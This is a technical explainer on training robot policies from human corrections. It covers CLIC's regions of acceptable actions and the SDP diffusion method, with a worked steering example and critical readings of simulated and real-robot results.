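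The reply doesn't apply when training starts only after the last correction, as in PHIL. The remaining options are to remove ties from the data before training or to use a training target that allows more than one good action, as methods that learn a set of acceptable actions try to do.

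## Replacing the pair with a set of acceptable actions

A correction can also give the learner a region of actions to aim for rather than a single target, as in CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections). Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues first posted the method in 2025 and revised it in April 2026 as *From Action Labels to Sets*. From each pair of human and agent actions, CLIC builds a region that contains the human's action and excludes the agent's. It assumes that the region contains at least one optimal action, though the human's action may be suboptimal and the region may also include bad actions.

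### Half-space, cone and ball

The simplest region is a *half-space*, which contains every action at least as close to the human's as to the agent's:

‖a − a_h‖ ≤ ‖a − a_n‖.

In the steering example, −0.25 is halfway between −0.6 and 0.1, so the region contains every steering value below −0.25. This includes all the values that safely pass the obstacle on the left, but also −0.3, which steers into the obstacle, and −1, which steers off the road.

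With more than one control, a half-space becomes very permissive. Suppose an action consists of steering and acceleration, and the supervisor changes only the steering, from (0.1, 0) to (−0.6, 0). The half-space then includes (−0.6, 1), the same swerve at full throttle, because that action is closer to the human's (a distance of 1.0) than to the agent's (1.22). A *cone-shaped* region keeps only actions that lie roughly in the direction in which the person moved the command. The full-throttle swerve is more than 50 degrees off that direction, so a cone that allows 30 degrees on either side excludes it.

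The third shape is a *ball* around the human action:

‖a − a_h‖ ≤ (1 − ε)‖a_n − a_h‖,

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the radius is half of 0.7, and the region runs from −0.95 to −0.25.

The ball depends only on the distance between the displaced action and the supervisor's, not on the direction. If the supervisor steers −0.6, the ball runs from −0.8 to −0.4 whether the agent proposed −0.2 (a crash) or −1 (off the road). The half-space covers steering below −0.4 in the first case and above −0.8 in the second.

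The right-hand pass at 0.6 is as good as the left-hand one, but none of the three regions built from the original pair of −0.6 and 0.1 contains it. The regions include variations on the person's action but not a different solution.

### Training towards the region

Membership of the region can be soft. For the half-space, a natural model is

p(a in region) = sigmoid([‖a − a_n‖ − ‖a − a_h‖]/T),

where a larger temperature T blurs the boundary more. With T = 0.1, steering −0.6 belongs with probability 0.999, −0.25 with probability 0.5 and 0.1 with probability 0.001. The formula has the same form as the choice model, with closeness to an action in place of utility.

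CLIC multiplies the current policy by this membership probability to get a *target distribution*,

π_target(a|s) ∝ p(a in region) π(a|s),

and trains the policy to reduce KL(π_target ‖ π). Suppose the policy steers −0.7 with probability 0.2, −0.5 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 with probability 0.7. With a hard boundary at −0.25, the target gives −0.7 a probability of two thirds and −0.5 one third. The policy's own preference between the two safe values survives. Cloning would have pulled both towards −0.6.

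With a hard boundary, the divergence equals −log π(region|s), the negative logarithm of the policy's total probability inside the region. It reaches its minimum of zero when the policy acts only inside the region, and then it no longer changes the policy. The pair loss has no such minimum, which is why it drove the Gaussian policy off the road. The table repeats the Gaussian calculation for the two regions, with the same standard deviation of 0.3.

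| Mean steering | Half-space loss | Ball loss (ε = 0.5) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | passes safely on the right |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | crash |
| −0.6 | 0.13 | 0.28 | passes safely on the left |
| −1 | 0.006 | 0.85 | leaves the road |

The half-space is unbounded on the left, so it still slightly favours −1 over −0.6, an overshoot that the ball removes. Like the pair loss and cloning, both regions give a higher loss to the policy that safely passes on the right than to the one that crashes.

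### Cloning and the pair loss as special cases

As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to the human action alone. The probability that the policy picks an action in a tiny ball is roughly the ball's volume times π(a_h|s), so the loss becomes the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, −log π(a_h|s), plus a constant.

The pair loss results from shrinking the list of alternatives instead. Suppose the policy could choose only between the two logged actions. The region contains a_h and not a_n, so the loss is

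−log[π(a_h|s)/(π(a_h|s) + π(a_n|s))] = −log sigmoid[log π(a_h|s) − log π(a_n|s)],

which is the preference loss with β = 1. Cloning thus treats every action other than the human's as wrong, while the pair loss treats only the displaced one as wrong. CLIC's region lies between them, and its size is a choice the developer makes.

### How further corrections narrow the region

A single half-space leaves a wide range of actions, so CLIC relies on several corrections at similar states. The first correction leaves all steering values below −0.25 as candidates. If the agent then steers −0.9 and the supervisor corrects this to −0.6, the second half-space is everything above −0.75. A third correction, from −0.3 to −0.6, gives everything below −0.45. The three half-spaces overlap only between −0.75 and −0.45, and every value in that range gets the car past.

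*From Action Labels to Sets* proves that the region converges to the optimal actions, whether there is one or several. With a single optimal action, if every correction's region contains that action, so does their overlap, and each new correction cuts away the part of the overlap around the agent's latest mistake. The overlap keeps shrinking only if the supervisor keeps correcting actions that are not optimal. A correction that points the wrong way breaks the argument, because its region may permanently exclude the optimal action from the overlap. The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, in which many real corrections moved a robot away from its goal, suggests that such corrections are not rare.

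The overlap is also partly an idealisation. A robot almost never sees the same state twice, so the network has to generalise across similar states.

### Whether a second route survives

When there are several optimal actions, the regions might not overlap, for example if one supervisor's corrections put the car on the left and another's put it on the right. CLIC's loss still works in this case because it adds up the losses of the individual regions and does not require an action to lie in all of them.

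In the earlier log of 40 entries, people replaced the agent's steering of 0.1 with −0.6 thirty times and its steering of −0.6 with 0.6 ten times. The acceptable region for the first correction lies on the left, and the region for the second, with ε = 0.5, runs from 0 to the right-hand limit. The summed loss is lowest when the policy passes on the left with probability 0.75 and puts 0.25 in the right-hand region. A policy that can represent two peaks keeps both routes, whereas fixed scores of +1 and −1 made the agent choose the right every time.

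But the right-hand region is wide enough to include the obstacle. It contains 0.1, and the loss does not distinguish 0.1 from 0.6 within the region. If the policy started out eight times as likely to steer 0.1 as 0.6, the target distribution would preserve that ratio, and the trained policy would still hit the obstacle about 22 per cent of the time. A later correction from 0.1 to 0.6 would fix this, as would a smaller ball. The problem arises because the ball's radius depends on the distance between the two actions. The actions are furthest apart when the disagreement is between two good routes, so that case produces the largest and least informative region.

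If people only demonstrate the left-hand pass, nothing stops training from removing the right-hand one. After training on the pair of −0.6 and 0.1, the earlier policy that chose from a list of steering values still passed on the right with probability 0.63, down from 0.8. The half-space built from the same pair gives the right-hand pass a target probability of zero, or 0.007 with the soft boundary above. In this case, replacing the pair with a region makes the loss of a good option worse.

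The main simulated experiments can't show whether CLIC keeps several options, because the scripted teacher corrects the learner for departing from the teacher's own action, even when the learner is following another good route. The success rates measure only how often tasks are completed, not how many different ways the learner completes them.

### Why a pair hardly constrains an expressive policy

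A Gaussian policy with a fixed spread can adjust only its mean, so one pair shifts its whole distribution over actions. An energy-based policy can score any action and represent almost any pattern of preferences, and a diffusion policy is similarly flexible. Either can learn to rank the two logged actions correctly while changing little else.

Suppose an energy-based policy gives a separate score to each of 21 steering values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and starts with all of them equally likely. The table shows the results, in percentages, of training it in two ways. The first trains on the single pair of −0.6 and 0.1 until their log-probabilities differ by 3, when the pair loss has already fallen to 0.05. The second trains fully on the two regions.

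| Training | Passes safely | Hits the obstacle | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 33.3 | 19.0 |
| Pair | 56.9 | 26.3 | 16.9 |
| Half-space | 62.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Ball (ε = 0.5) | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Training on the pair makes 0.1 rare but leaves the other steering values that hit the obstacle almost as likely as before. Cloning the person's action would put all the probability on −0.6 and pass safely every time, which is better still if the person steers well.

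The pair has less effect as the number of alternatives grows. A chunk of 16 such steering values has more than 10²¹ possible versions. If all of them start out equally likely, a gap of 3 makes the human's chunk about 4.5 times as likely as it was, but the policy would still almost never produce it. A real network generalises from one chunk to similar ones, so the pair has more effect than this, but how it generalises depends on the network and not on anything the person did.

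### CLIC's simulated results

On four simulated tasks, *From Action Labels to Sets* compared two versions of CLIC with proxy value propagation and a diffusion policy that cloned the corrections. It then repeated the comparison with Gaussian noise in the teacher's actions.

| Method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CLIC, two kinds of region | 0.954 and 0.974 | 0.906 and 0.933 |
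| Diffusion policy, cloning | 0.960 | 0.340 |
| Proxy value propagation | 0.066 | 0.039 |

With accurate corrections, the regions of acceptable actions had no clear advantage over copying the corrections. Noise lowered the cloned policy's performance by 62 points and CLIC's by four or five. This fits the idea behind the regions, since noisy corrections of −0.5 and −0.7 give a cloned policy conflicting targets, while an action of −0.6 can satisfy both regions.

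The near-total failure of proxy value propagation is harder to interpret. The method scores two actions and relies on the network to generalize to the rest. That should work less well as actions gain dimensions, and Peng and colleagues had tested it mainly on driving commands with two numbers. Much of their method's success also came from temporal-difference learning, so the results of any reimplementation depend heavily on how it handles that part. The figure of 0.066 is good evidence that fixed labels on two actions are not enough for these arm tasks, but much weaker evidence about the original driving method.

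### Regions for action chunks

CLIC's energy-based policies are difficult to train and to combine with action chunks. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the ball to diffusion policies. The method, SDP, gives each time step of a chunk its own ball, whose radius is r times the distance between the human's and the agent's actions at that step. The factor r corresponds to 1 − ε. A chunk belongs to the set only if each of its actions lies in the ball for its step.

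Since a diffusion policy doesn't readily give the probabilities in CLIC's loss, SDP samples suitable chunks and imitates those:

1. Start from random noise or from the human's chunk, and run the last 16 of the policy's 100 denoising steps.
2. After each denoising step, check every action in the chunk. If an action lies outside its ball, replace it with the human action for that time step.
3. Repeat until there are 16 sampled chunks for each pair.
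4. Train the policy on these samples with its ordinary imitation loss.

Suppose the human's chunk begins −0.6, −0.6, −0.4, the agent's begins 0.1, 0.0, −0.3, and r = 0.5. The radii are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.05. If a denoising step produces −0.5, −0.2, −0.42, the first and third values stay and the second becomes −0.6. The next denoising step can then smooth out the join.

No part of this procedure pushes the policy away from the displaced action. SDP is cloning with varied targets, and the displaced action determines how much they may vary. Near-ties therefore do far less harm than under a preference loss. When the agent proposes −0.58 and the person steers −0.6, the ball shrinks to almost nothing and the policy harmlessly imitates −0.6. When the person replaces a right-hand pass with a left-hand one, SDP gives the right-hand pass no more support than cloning does, because all the samples lie near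 the left-hand pass.

SDP's pairing rule is stricter about human control than the others, because every action on the better side must come from the person. An operator therefore has to keep control for a full chunk of 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds on the real robots. To build the worse side, the software queries the policy for a new prediction every two steps during the takeover, from states that the human's movement produced. It then joins the pieces into a chunk that the policy never predicted as a whole.

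When an operator let go too early, Li and colleagues could later fill the gap with the robot's action if the operator judged it close to what they would have done. The accepted proposal then becomes a positive example. Pair-based methods usually fail to use accepted proposals this way.

### What the region added in simulation

Li and colleagues tested SDP on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a square nut over a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted teacher checked the robot every two steps, took over if the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold, and kept control for 32 steps. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks, with three training runs per task.

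| Training signal | Policy | Accurate | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions (SDP) | diffusion, chunks | 0.918 | 0.865 |
| Cloning | diffusion, chunks | 0.878 | 0.711 |
| Cloning and DPO | diffusion, chunks | 0.691 | 0.621 |
| Regions (CLIC) | energy-based, single actions | 0.772 | 0.606 |
| Cloning | energy-based, single actions | 0.559 | 0.293 |

Within each kind of policy, learning from regions of acceptable actions beat cloning, and the gap was larger when the corrections were noisy. For diffusion policies with accurate corrections, the gap was only four points, mostly from the block-pushing task, where the success rate was 0.729 for SDP and 0.633 for cloning.

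Even with noise, CLIC itself did worse here than diffusion cloning, scoring 0.606 to 0.711, although *From Action Labels to Sets* had reported CLIC ahead by almost 60 points. The noise and the experimental set-up may explain the reversal. Either way, the choice of policy can matter more than the choice between a region and a single target.

The result for DPO bears most directly on pairs. DPO matched cloning on the block-pushing task with accurate corrections, but scored 0.689 against cloning's 0.951 on the nut task and 0.518 against 0.934 on the two-armed task. Li and colleagues suggest that ordering two chunks is a weak signal that leaves the rest of the action space unconstrained. That explains why the pairs might not help, but not why DPO scored 26 and 42 points lower than cloning. DPO also cloned the human's chunks, so adding an uninformative term should have left its success rate close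 to cloning's.

The damage could come from ties, where the robot's proposed chunk is nearly as good as the teacher's. The teacher keeps control for 32 steps whatever the robot proposes, so ties become more common as the policy improves, and the preference loss still pushes the policy away from the robot's chunks. No experiment tests this explanation, but the result weakens the suggestion that adding a cloning term would have fixed PHIL's training on mixed corrections.

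The test with noise was fairly favourable to the regions. The noise had a standard deviation of half the distance between the optimal action and the robot's, capped at 0.04, so the teacher's errors were small whenever the robot was nearly right. Li and colleagues also used r = 0.6 for the noisy corrections and 0.1 for the accurate ones. For a one-dimensional action and a distance small enough that the cap doesn't apply, I calculate that the ball contains the optimal action about 77 per cent of the time with r = 0.6 and 16 per cent with r = 0.1. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the operators are can't set r this way in advance. However, Li and colleagues found that success held up over a wide range of values and fell to roughly the level of cloning when the radius was close to zero.

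The way the sampler enforces the region also affects performance. On the nut task, replacing actions outside the region with the human's action gave success rates of 0.988 with accurate corrections and 0.946 with noisy ones. Replacing them with random points inside the ball did almost as well. Steering the denoising towards the human's action instead gave 0.890 and 0.448.

Corrections collected with SDP were also better training data than those collected with a cloned policy. Policies trained on them afterwards did better, whichever training method was used. In a plot of recorded paths, the SDP robot covered a wider band around the teacher's route. This variation exposes the robot to more states that need correcting, but variation around one route is not evidence of several routes.

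### Two tasks on real robots

In the first real-robot task in the work on CLIC, an arm pushes a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. Li and colleagues trained on 50 demonstrations, then had a person correct the robot as it ran SDP for 40 episodes. They retrained SDP and a cloned diffusion policy on the combined data, and tested both from the same 40 starting positions at each level of difficulty.

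| Training data | Level | SDP | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | medium | 23/40 | 18/40 |
| Demonstrations | hard | 0/40 | 0/40 |
| With corrections | medium | 39/40 | 35/40 |
| With corrections | hard | 35/40 | 23/40 |

The lead of 30 percentage points on the hard level is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. But SDP had more relevant data, because the person had corrected its mistakes and not the cloned policy's.

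The second task was assembling a small round table, with 30 demonstrations and three rounds of corrections. Both methods did better with the corrections than with a similar amount of data from 30 extra demonstrations. In the demonstrations, 41 per cent of the steps went to tightening parts, where the robot seldom failed, while the corrections clustered around the difficult insertions. SDP's lead over cloning was largest with corrections. With demonstrations alone, it was about ten percentage points, a difference of two trials out of the 20 run per setting.

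Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains on corrections to SDP's use of the displaced actions. But SDP also beat cloning on a standard set of simulated demonstrations, where there is no displaced action and SDP generates one at a fixed distance from the human's. Some of the benefit must therefore come from varying the target at all. The experiments do not include training on the same corrections with balls of one fixed size, which would show how much the real displaced actions add.

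### The price of a region

A region needs a measure of distance between actions that tracks their quality at least roughly. In the table-assembly task, one action combines the gripper's position, its orientation and a command to open or close it. If the operator changes only the gripper command, from 0 to 1, and leaves the position as the robot proposed, the ball with r = 0.1 would allow a position error of 0.1. That is twice the deviation that prompted the scripted teacher to step in during the simulations. The human's agreement about the position has no effect on the ball, because a single radius covers all the parts of the action.

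Li and colleagues set r to 0.01 for the corrections in this task and to 0.1 in the block task. CLIC also needs a value for ε or for the width of its cone, and a temperature if the boundary is soft. Sampling the chunks took about 38 per cent of SDP's training time. In the simulated comparison, SDP trained for 200 steps at the end of each episode and the other diffusion methods for 1,000, to keep the total time comparable.
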